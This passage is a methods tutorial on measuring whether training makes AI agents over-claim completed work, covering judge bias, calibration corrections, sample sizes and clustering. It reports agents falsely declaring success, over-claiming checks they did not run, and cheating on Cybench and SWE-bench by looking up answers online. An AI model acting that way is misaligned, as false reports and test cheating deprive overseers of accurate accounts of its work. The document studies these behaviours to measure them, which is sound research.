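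Choosing checkpoints on the final set can bias delta more directly. Suppose each arm has five checkpoints with the same true over-claim rate, and each measured rate has a standard error of two points. On average, the highest of five such measurements lies about 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, and the lowest lies equally far below it. If she picks the highest checkpoint from the over-claiming arm and the lowest from the accurate arm, the expected delta is

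$$1.16 \times 2 + 1.16 \times 2 \approx 4.6$$

points, although training made no difference. Checkpoints from one training run tend to resemble each other, which would reduce this figure. A researcher could make this choice in good faith, believing that she was selecting the models in which training had worked best.

She avoids the problem by deciding in advance to use the last checkpoint of every run. If she wants to choose between checkpoints, she uses the development set and applies the same rule to both arms. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* notes that model developers also use benchmarks to select checkpoints, so a leaked benchmark can inflate a model's score and also lead them to choose a worse model.

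Before she opens the final set, she runs the whole procedure once on the development set, including the scoring and the analysis code, to find technical faults. She also writes down a rule for excluding tasks, for instance when a task's tools crash for reasons unrelated to the agent, and someone who does not know which arm produced which log applies it. If she decides to change the rubric after seeing the final results, she reports the original analysis first and tests the new rubric on new task families, because the old final set has become a development set.

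### Agents that can look things up

Even when test tasks are kept separate from training tasks, an agent with internet access can look up answers during the test. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviewed the logs of its own agent evaluations in late 2025. It used a language model to search the logs and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 once. On 498 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.

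Separating training from test data would not have prevented this, because the agents found the answers during the test. CAISI had allowed internet access on the programming tasks so that agents could install the software they needed. Information can also leak without the internet, as in another case where agents found a solution that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

In the over-claiming experiment, an agent might find a way around the obstacle. Suppose the experimenter removes 30 files from a public code repository and asks for a review of the whole repository. An agent with internet access could download the missing files, review them all and truthfully report a complete review. If the scoring program was written as though the files were out of reach, it would wrongly count this report as an over-claim. If agents in one arm searched online more often than those in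 the other, this error would also affect delta.

She therefore installs the necessary software in advance, blocks internet access and starts every attempt in a fresh copy of the environment, so that no agent can read a report left by an earlier one. She removes old versions of files from the repository's history and writes fictional documents where she can. She also searches the logs for attempts to reach the network or open files outside the task. CAISI found few successful cases but many failed attempts, and warns that its search may have missed some.

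## Scoring reports without favouring one model

The two models in the invented experiment write 2,500 final reports, and the experimenter must decide whether each one conflicts with the log. If her scoring method makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models' reports, delta usually comes out too small. If it makes more mistakes on one model's reports, delta can also show a difference where none exists or have the wrong sign.

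### Computed facts first

The most reliable evidence comes from a program that checks the log or the final state of the files and databases. If the agent reports checking twelve invoices and the program finds that it opened nine, the experimenter does not have to rely on anyone's impression. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, compared such checks with a judge on 120 completed tasks that human annotators had also assessed. The program's verdicts matched the humans' on 113 tasks and the judge's matched them on 95, although the program and the judge used the same checklist. Important mistakes in desktop software often look tiny, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones, but a program catches this because it reads the cells directly.

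A computed check tests only what its author thought to test. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." But the user's pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) tracked a different branch in another copy of the repository, so the changes never reached it. A program that checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong. The experimenter knows the obstacle in each of her tasks, so she can write checks for the claims she expects, such as how many items the agent opened, which tests it ran and whether they passed.

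Programs are much worse at reading free text. "I went through the invoices and everything is in order" may or may not claim that the agent checked all twelve. She therefore uses a judge to read the report and, as Smyth and colleagues did in OverclaimBench, gives the judge the report and the computed facts but not the log. The judge doesn't need the log as long as the computed facts cover the report's claims.

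Some claims will fall outside the list of facts. If a report mentions an email to a supplier and no check covers emails, a judge has to search the log. The experimenter tells the judge to quote the lines that contradict the claim, and a person confirms them. This catches false alarms but not over-claims that the judge missed, so the experimenter also needs people to read some of the reports the judge passed.

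A judge that sees only the task and the report is the weakest option, because it can tell whether the report claims to have finished the job, such as checking twelve invoices, but not whether the claim is true. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested such a judge on customer-support agents. The prompt told the judge not to flag a fault just because it could not verify a step, but its false-alarm rate was still 0.330.

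### How confident wording misleads judges

Even a judge that sees the full transcript can be unreliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the environment's state shows it has not. The larger of the study's two collections comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program checks whether the final state meets the task's requirements.

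Of 9,876 tau2-bench transcripts from eight model families, 1,730 ended in failure. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the closing message, for example "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels matched this sorting on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The second collection bases its labels on a database field instead of wording. Agents record success or failure in this field after attempting tasks in AppWorld, which simulates apps for email, payments and shopping. Advani kept 1,879 failed attempts by the two types of agent that sometimes admit failure. The agent had recorded a success in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

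Advani tested judges on 295 of the tau2-bench transcripts and 200 of the AppWorld ones. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence in that verdict, which together give each transcript a failure score. Advani measured the judges' quality by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. On tau2-bench, this is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

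Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of five judges on tau2-bench. It scored 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and 0.632 when it saw the whole transcript and the full task specification, including the expected actions. The 0.640 probably slightly overstates the judges' ability, because it is the highest score among 28 combinations of judge and prompt. On AppWorld, where the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures using only the agent's sequence of calls, the best score was 0.537.

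The judges seemed to rely on confident closing language. Among failed tau2-bench tasks, they gave honest failures higher failure scores than false successes, with an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.30. For three judges, the average gap in score was 0.27 to 0.36. Some gap is unsurprising, since an agent that admits failure tells the judge that the task failed. A small test gave more direct evidence. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to claim success, without changing the tool calls. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 transcripts (24%).

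Newer models may do better, and Advani asked whether the agent had completed the task, not whether the log contradicted its report. Still, the experimenter cannot assume that her judge is free of this weakness, which would be especially damaging in her experiment because she has trained one arm to claim more than it did. If such claims make the judge less likely to flag a report, it will miss more over-claims in that arm and delta will look too small. Matching the tone of the training reports reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because the claim to have finished may itself sway the judge.

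Advani also trained simple classifiers on word frequencies, which reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks. They are useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read first. If they were used to score this experiment, they could err in the opposite direction and make delta look too large. They learn that words like "successfully" are typical of false successes, so they might flag accurate reports from the over-claiming arm because of their style.

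### How judge errors change delta

Let $R$ be an arm's true over-claim rate, $\mathrm{Se}$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of over-claims it labels correctly) and $\mathrm{Sp}$ its specificity (the share of accurate reports it labels correctly). The judge flags some real over-claims and some accurate reports, so the rate it reports is

$$\tilde R = \mathrm{Se}\,R + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-R) = J R + (1-\mathrm{Sp}), \qquad J = \mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1.$$

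The quantity $J$ is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 in both arms of the invented experiment, where the true rates are 40% and 30%. It reports

$$0.85 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.60 = 0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.70 = 0.325.$$

The first figure is right only because the missed over-claims and the false alarms happen to cancel. The judge gets the direction of the difference between the arms right but understates its size, giving 7.5 points instead of 10. When both arms share the same error rates, the term $1-\mathrm{Sp}$ drops out of the difference, so the observed difference is $J\Delta$, here 0.75 × 10.

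Now suppose that confident wording lowers the judge's sensitivity to 0.65 in the over-claiming arm only. The judge then reports 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 32% for that arm and still 32.5% for the other. Delta is now −0.5 points, and the experimenter would conclude that the training data had made no difference. She would be unlikely to notice the problem from the judge's overall accuracy, which falls only from 88% to 84%.

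*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found a similar problem in real data. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer had an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were flagged correctly with the share of unsupported claims that the scorer caught, and 1 is perfect.) But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. With only 48 answers per prompt, chance could explain some of that spread.

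Crayton then compared the scorer with a reference rater on 300 matched cases. The scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims under a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than under a neutral prompt. The reference rater measured a gap of 2.3 points, which could have been zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the study shows that the choice of scorer can determine a result, but not that the smaller gap was the true one.

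### Correcting the rates

If the experimenter knows the judge's error rates, she can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from epidemiology, which estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. To find the judge's error rates, people label a sample of reports, called the calibration set, and the researcher compares their labels with the judge's.

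It would be cheaper to label reports from one arm only and use the same error rates for both. In the case where sensitivity differs between the arms, this does not work:

| Error rates used in the correction | Over-claiming arm | Accurate arm | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw judge labels) | 32.0% | 32.5% | −0.5 points |
| The accurate arm's, for both | 29.3% | 30.0% | −0.7 points |
| The over-claiming arm's, for both | 40.0% | 40.9% | −0.9 points |
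| Each arm's own | 40.0% | 30.0% | +10.0 points |

Correcting both arms with the same error rates divides the observed delta by a single $J$. If $J$ is positive, this makes delta larger but cannot change its sign. Recovering the ten points requires calibrating each arm separately.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because it still works when the calibration set and the test set have different shares of positive cases. This requires the judge's error rates to depend only on the true label. That condition may fail when the two models write their reports in different styles.

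In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated applying one shared correction to two models when the judge's $J$ differed between them. One model's true accuracy was five points higher than the other's, and the judge's $J$ was 0.3 for the weaker model. The shared correction became more biased as the difference in $J$ grew, and at a difference of 0.3 the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the raw one.

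Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
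| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw labels favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error much worse. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Separate Rogan–Gladen calibration avoided a confident wrong answer, but its interval was too wide to be useful because the formula divides by $J$, which was only 0.09 for Gemma.

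PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, handles a weak judge better. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

$$\hat R = R_{\text{human}} + \lambda\left(\tilde R_{\text{all}} - \tilde R_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

Here $\tilde R_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's rate on the unlabelled reports and $\tilde R_{\text{sample}}$ is its rate on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate depends more on the human labels. In biology, this gave the right sign but overestimated the size of the gap.

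Similar-looking error rates are not enough to justify a shared correction. In mathematics, the difference between the two models' values of $J$ could have been due to chance, and their true accuracies were almost equal. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore advises researchers to justify any shared calibration, and to report each model's $J$ and the difference between them, with intervals. If $J$ is low, they should weaken their claims instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result.

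### How many reports people need to label

The calibration set is itself a sample, so its error carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\tilde R(1-\tilde R)}{n} + \frac{(1-R)^2\,\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + \frac{R^2\,\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of reports the judge labels, and people have labelled $m_0$ accurate reports and $m_1$ over-claims.

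Suppose people label 200 random reports per arm in the invented experiment and find about 80 over-claims in one arm and 60 in the other. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.65 in one arm and 0.85 in the other, the corrected delta has a standard error of about 6.5 points, even though the judge labelled 2,500 reports. The 400 human labels alone would give a more precise estimate, with a standard error of 4.7 points.

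A better judge changes this. If giving it the computed facts raised its sensitivity to 0.95 and its specificity to 0.97 in both arms, the standard error would fall to 2.9 points with the same 400 human labels. She should therefore improve the judge before paying for more labels. (These figures treat all reports as independent, so the true errors are larger.)

Small calibration sets can make the correction too imprecise to be useful. When Crayton corrected one comparison with 48 labelled answers per prompt, the estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Small sets can also hide differences in the judge's errors between the two arms. With 80 labelled over-claims in one arm and 60 in the other, the difference in the judge's sensitivity has a standard error of about seven points. A 20-point drop in sensitivity would usually show up, but a ten-point drop would often go unnoticed,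 even though it would reduce the observed delta from 7.5 points to 3.5.

The experimenter draws the calibration sample at random and uses the same tasks in both arms. She can then calculate delta on these reports twice, once from the human labels and once from the judge's, to see how far the judge distorts it. A separate sample of difficult reports helps her find faults in the rubric, but she should not use it to estimate error rates. In Crayton's study, the same scorer had an F1 score of 0.669 on a sample with many difficult cases.

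### Hiding the arm from the scorers

Neither the judge nor the human raters should be able to see which arm a report came from. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checking whether an agent had completed a database migration queried the database and found strong evidence of success. But its instructions included an expert's claim that the agent had failed, and its final verdict followed that claim. A folder name such as "overclaim_arm" could influence a judge in a similar way.

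The experimenter removes model names, folder names and run numbers, and gives each report a random code. She then shuffles the reports from both arms together, so that if the raters become stricter over time, or the provider updates the judge model halfway through, the change affects both arms about equally. The judge scores each report in a separate call, with the same rubric and settings.

Removing names does not hide a model's writing style. To test whether style affects the labels, the researcher can rewrite 100 reports in a more confident tone without changing any claim, and have the judge score both versions. If many labels change, she revises the rubric or relies more on computed checks. She does this on the development set, before the judge scores the final reports.

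The human raters see the log and the computed facts because they, like the judge, could mistake a confident report for a true one. They do not know which result the experimenter expects, and they record their label before they see the judge's. Two raters label part of the sample independently, which shows how often the rubric leaves room for disagreement.

A second judge from a different model family is another useful check, because a judge may favour text from its own family. Crayton's reference rater and a second rater from another family disagreed on only 4.75% of 1,200 answers, but even that much disagreement could matter, because seven changed labels out of 600 would have erased the 2.3-point gap. The experimenter calculates delta separately with each judge. If the results differ substantially, she has people label the reports on which the judges disagree. Agreement would not prove that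 both judges are right, since both could be biased towards confident wording.

Finally, the experimenter decides in advance how to count refusals and empty reports. Smyth and colleagues repeated eight runs in which open-weight models had returned no review. In a comparison of two arms, repeating such runs gives the model that fails more often extra chances to over-claim. The experimenter therefore repeats an attempt only if the log shows a technical fault outside the model, such as a crashed server. A refusal or an empty report contains no false claim, so she counts it as not over-claiming and keeps it among the 1,250. She also reports how many refusals and empty reports each arm produced.

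Garbled reports are harder to classify because they might contain an over-claim that nobody can make out. Suppose each arm has 1,250 reports, of which 50 in the over-claiming arm and 20 in the accurate arm are unreadable. Among the readable reports, 500 in the over-claiming arm and 375 in the accurate arm contain over-claims. If no unreadable report is counted as an over-claim, delta is 10 points. It would fall to (500 − 395)/1,250 = 8.4 points if only the accurate arm's unreadable reports were all over-claims, and rise to (550 − 375)/1,250 = 14 points if only the over-claiming arm's were. She reports this range next to the main result.

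## How many tasks and answers are needed

The experimenter has decided that a delta of ten points would matter, and now has to work out how many tasks and answers she needs to detect it. This calculation treats the two trained models as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. It also leaves out judge errors, which would raise the numbers needed.

### False alarms and missed differences

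Two models with the same true over-claim rate will rarely score exactly the same on a test. A researcher therefore claims a difference only if the measured delta is large compared with its standard error, usually more than 1.96 times as large. If the true delta is zero and the estimates are normally distributed, 5% of experiments will cross this threshold by chance (the false-positive rate), half in each direction.

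Power is the probability that an experiment crosses the threshold when a true difference of a given size exists. If the true delta is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate falls short half the time and the power is 50%. For a power of 80%, the true delta has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of normally distributed estimates lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below their average. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

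$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\mathrm{SE} \approx 2.80\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

To detect a difference of ten points, the experimenter needs a standard error of about 3.6 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the minimum detectable difference is not a significance threshold, so she could still detect a smaller difference with some luck. At that standard error, she would detect a true delta of seven points half the time and one of five points 29% of the time. Only estimates above seven points count as positive findings, so if the true delta were five, every positive finding would overstate it by at least two points.

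A result that only just reaches significance usually comes from an experiment that was too small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, whose scores on 10,042 questions differ by 0.46 points. One standard test gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.054. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

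### Separate tasks for each model

In the simplest design, each model attempts its own set of $n$ tasks once. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of their difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Setting $\delta = p_1 - p_2$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

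where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. The table uses a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%.

| True rates | Delta | Tasks per model | Expected over-claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 10 points | 354 | 142 and 106 |
| 40% and 35% | 5 points | 1,468 | 587 and 514 |
| 20% and 10% | 10 points | 197 | 39 and 20 |
| 5% and 2% | 3 points | 586 | 29 and 12 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 2,316 | 46 and 23 |

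Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Low rates vary less by chance, so a ten-point difference is easier to detect between 20% and 10% than between 40% and 30%. But the rates of rare behaviours seldom differ by that much. If training doubled the 1.8% rate of severe overselling that Transluce found in one of its datasets, a researcher would need about 1,269 sessions per model to detect the change.

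### The same tasks for both models

Both models in the invented experiment attempt the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for this case that separates variation between tasks from variation between repeated answers.

On task $t$, the models over-claim with probabilities $p^O_t$ and $p^A_t$. The difference between these probabilities varies across tasks, and Miller writes its variance as $\omega^2$.

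A single attempt gives only a yes or a no, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Let $\sigma_O^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$ be the averages of this quantity over the tasks for the two models. If each model makes $K$ independent attempts at every task, averaging them divides this variance by $K$. The measured difference on a randomly chosen task then has variance

$$\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_O^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K}.$$

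Averaging over $n$ unrelated tasks divides the whole expression by $n$. Its square root is the standard error of delta, so the required number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_O^2/K + \sigma_A^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

For the invented experiment, the experimenter assumes $\omega^2 = 0.06$, $\sigma_O^2 = 0.14$ and $\sigma_A^2 = 0.11$. With one answer per task, she needs 7.85 × 0.31/0.01, or 244 tasks. She would need 354 if each model had its own tasks.

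The saving comes from tasks that are difficult for both models. Suppose each model's over-claim probability varies across tasks with a variance of 0.10, and the two sets of probabilities have a covariance of 0.07. Then

$$\omega^2 = 0.10 + 0.10 - 2 \times 0.07 = 0.06.$$

If both models are likely to over-claim on the same tasks, subtracting one model's result from the other's removes much of the variation between tasks. With no covariance between the models' results, $\omega^2$ would be 0.20 and pairing would not help.

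Pairing can save more than this. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard and found that Miller's unpaired formula needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. In the invented experiment, the factor is 1.45 because single answers from the two models have a correlation of only 0.31.

Kotawala also warns that applying the correction for pairing to a formula that includes only one model's variance wrongly halves the calculated number of tasks. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this mistake gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028. An easy way to check a sample-size calculator is to enter 40% and 30% without pairing, which should give roughly 355 tasks per model.

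*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models. It treats each score as the sum of a model effect, a family effect, a task effect and noise. For two models tested on the same tasks, it reproduces Miller's paired result. When Mandujano Reyes left the task effect out of an analysis of six models, the standard error of a difference rose from 0.0130 to 0.0157, close to the unpaired value.

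The extension is useful here because the experimenter also tests the base model and a neutral fine-tune, and four models form six pairs. In a simulation with four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 5% level gave at least one false positive 19.2% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests reduced that rate to 4.2%. The experimenter chose delta in advance as her main comparison, so she can test it at the full 5%.

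### More tasks or more answers

Repeated answers reduce only part of the uncertainty:

| Answers per task from each model | Tasks needed | Total answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 244 |
| 2 | 146 | 292 |
| 5 | 87 | 435 |
| 20 | 57 | 1,140 |
| Unlimited | 48 | Unlimited |

The experimenter would need 48 tasks even with unlimited answers to each one, because repeated answers cannot reduce $\omega^2$. Repeated answers show how the models behave on the tasks she has, but not how they would behave on others.

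Counting repeated answers as new tasks can make an experiment look far more precise than it is. Suppose each model attempts ten tasks 100 times. A researcher who treated the results as 1,000 independent pairs would calculate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.31/1000}$, or 1.8 points. The correct figure is $\sqrt{(0.06 + 0.25/100)/10}$, or 7.9 points. To avoid this mistake, she can average the answers to each task and calculate the standard error from the ten averages.

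Some repetition is still worthwhile, because a single answer can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour on a task. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18.

The best number of answers depends on their cost. If making one task costs $c$ times as much as obtaining and scoring one answer from each model, the cheapest design for a given precision uses

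$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_O^2 + \sigma_A^2}{\omega^2}}$$

answers per task. In the invented experiment, the fraction is 0.25/0.06, or about 4.2. Five answers are therefore best if a task costs about six times as much as a pair of answers. If tasks cost more than that, for example because a person must build and check each environment, additional answers become worthwhile.

When new items are easy to get, repeating answers can waste much of the budget. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between items explained about 80% of the variance, and repeating every call three times was 1.6 to 2.4 times more error-prone than spending the same budget on new items first. A researcher can also repeat only some of the tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used a coding benchmark to test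 a method for dividing a budget between new tasks and repeats. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make each model give nearly the same answer every time, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between tasks. For example, if one model over-claims on a task in 45% of attempts and the other in 30%, both might write an accurate report every time at temperature zero, and the difference would disappear.

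### Tasks from the same family

The figure of 87 is for unrelated tasks, but the experimenter's tasks come in families of ten. If the over-claiming data affect how a model reports on one set of accounts, they will probably have a similar effect on another set from the same template. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this similarity as the share of the variance in the task-level differences that lies between families.

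To see its effect, suppose each measured difference has variance $V$ and any two from the same family have covariance $\rho V$. The variance of the average over $m$ tasks contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{mV + m(m-1)\rho V}{m^2} = \frac{V}{m}\,\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With ten tasks per family and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. This raises the requirement from 87 tasks (86.3 before rounding) to about 242, so the invented experiment has 25 families and 250 tasks.

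The standard error of delta is then $\sqrt{0.11 \times 2.8/250}$, or 3.5 points. She would get 1.9 points if she treated all reports as independent and 13.4 points if she counted each family as a single result.

An intraclass correlation of 0.2 means that the true delta varies between families with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the average delta is 10 points, about two thirds of families would have a delta between −5 and 25 points. The correlation increases only when the training data affects delta differently across families. If a family's tasks make both models over-claim more by the same amount, the increase cancels out in delta.

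At five answers per task, the choice of families and tasks affects the minimum detectable difference as follows:

| Families | Tasks per family | Total tasks | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 14.2 points |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 9.8 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 7.9 points |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 9.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 7.0 points |

If the experimenter doubles the number of tasks by adding ten to each family, the detectable difference falls only from 9.8 to 9.1 points. If she adds 25 new families instead, it falls to 7.0. Even an unlimited number of tasks in the original 25 families could not lower it below 8.3. Raising the number of answers per task from five to 20 would lower it only to 9.2 and require 3,750 more reports per model.

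The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of about 0.74 for variants of the same school maths problem on one benchmark, and about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same repository on another. With ten tasks per family, the experimenter would need about 661 tasks at the higher value and about 117 at the lower.

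Qiu also compared ways of choosing 100 maths problems. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, a 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Qiu's figures describe one model's score, not the difference between two models. Part of the effect of clustering might cancel in a paired comparison, but it does not always do so. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard with questions from 14 subjects. When Kotawala treated all questions as independent, four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power. Accounting for the subjects raised that number to six.

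The small number of families also makes the standard error uncertain, so the multiplier of 2.80 is slightly too low. With 25 families it should be about 2.92, which raises the minimum detectable difference from 9.8 to 10.3 points. The power to detect ten points is therefore about 78% rather than 80%. The experimenter accepts this small loss of power, although adding two families would make up for it.

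### A study that planned for independent pairs

A code-review experiment shows how repeated answers can undermine a sample-size calculation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested whether language models edit code better when each review comment quotes the line it refers to. Seven models attempted 36 tasks both with the quoted comments and with a plain list of the requested changes.

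Lamberti planned the study from a pilot of 42 pairs of runs. One calculation required 55 pairs per model and another required 92 runs per condition. Both treated the pairs as independent. The number of tasks was already fixed at 36, so Lamberti obtained more pairs in the main study by repeating each task 13 times under both conditions. This gave 468 pairs per model, which appeared to be far more than enough.

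But repeats of the same task tended to give similar differences. The design effect for 13 repeats is $1 + 12\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between repeats of a task. It ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. For Claude Sonnet's output length it was 10.3, so 468 pairs contained about as much information as 45 independent pairs. For one open-weight model's correctness it was 12.4, so the equivalent was about 38 independent pairs, only slightly more than the number of tasks.

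Lamberti therefore averaged the repeats and based the final analysis on the 36 tasks. This analysis still found that four of the five open-weight models were correct more often with the quoted comments, because the gains were large (9 to 31 points). However, the smallest difference in correctness that the study could reliably detect reached 21 points for one model. Lamberti concludes that adding more tasks, but not more repeats, would have raised the power.

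### Rare over-claims and small samples

The formulas so far rely on the normal approximation, which can fail when over-claims are rare or the test is small. Suppose one model attempts 50 different tasks once each and never over-claims. Its estimated standard error is zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 accurate reports can't prove that the model never over-claims.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but it calculates the standard error from the possible true rate instead of the observed rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

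$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For no over-claims in 50 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of two rates into an interval for their difference. If $l_1$, $u_1$, $l_2$ and $u_2$ are the lower and upper Wilson limits of the two rates, its limits are

$$\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\Delta + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - l_2)^2}.$$

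A second version, for paired data, adds a term for the correlation between the models. That term is zero when one of them never over-claims, as in this example:

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson or Newcombe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 of 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Difference of 4 points | −1.4 to 9.4 points | −3.7 to 13.5 points |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that approximation only for large samples. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Intervals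 from the bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data, were also too narrow.

For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method treats all rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the data. For 0 over-claims in 50 attempts, its 95% interval is 0.05% to 7.0%, almost the same as Wilson's. To compare two models on small samples, they prefer Bayesian intervals because these are easier to adapt to paired data. Critics object that the result depends on the starting assumption, but in the team's simulations Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as normal-approximation intervals even when that assumption was wrong.

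Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for thousands of independent items. The invented experiment has 1,250 reports per model and middling over-claim rates, so the approximation should be adequate for the individual reports. The small number of families, 25, is a greater concern. In the simulations with clustered questions, even normal intervals that accounted for clustering were too narrow in small samples. Qiu found a similar problem when resampling whole templates. The 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten.

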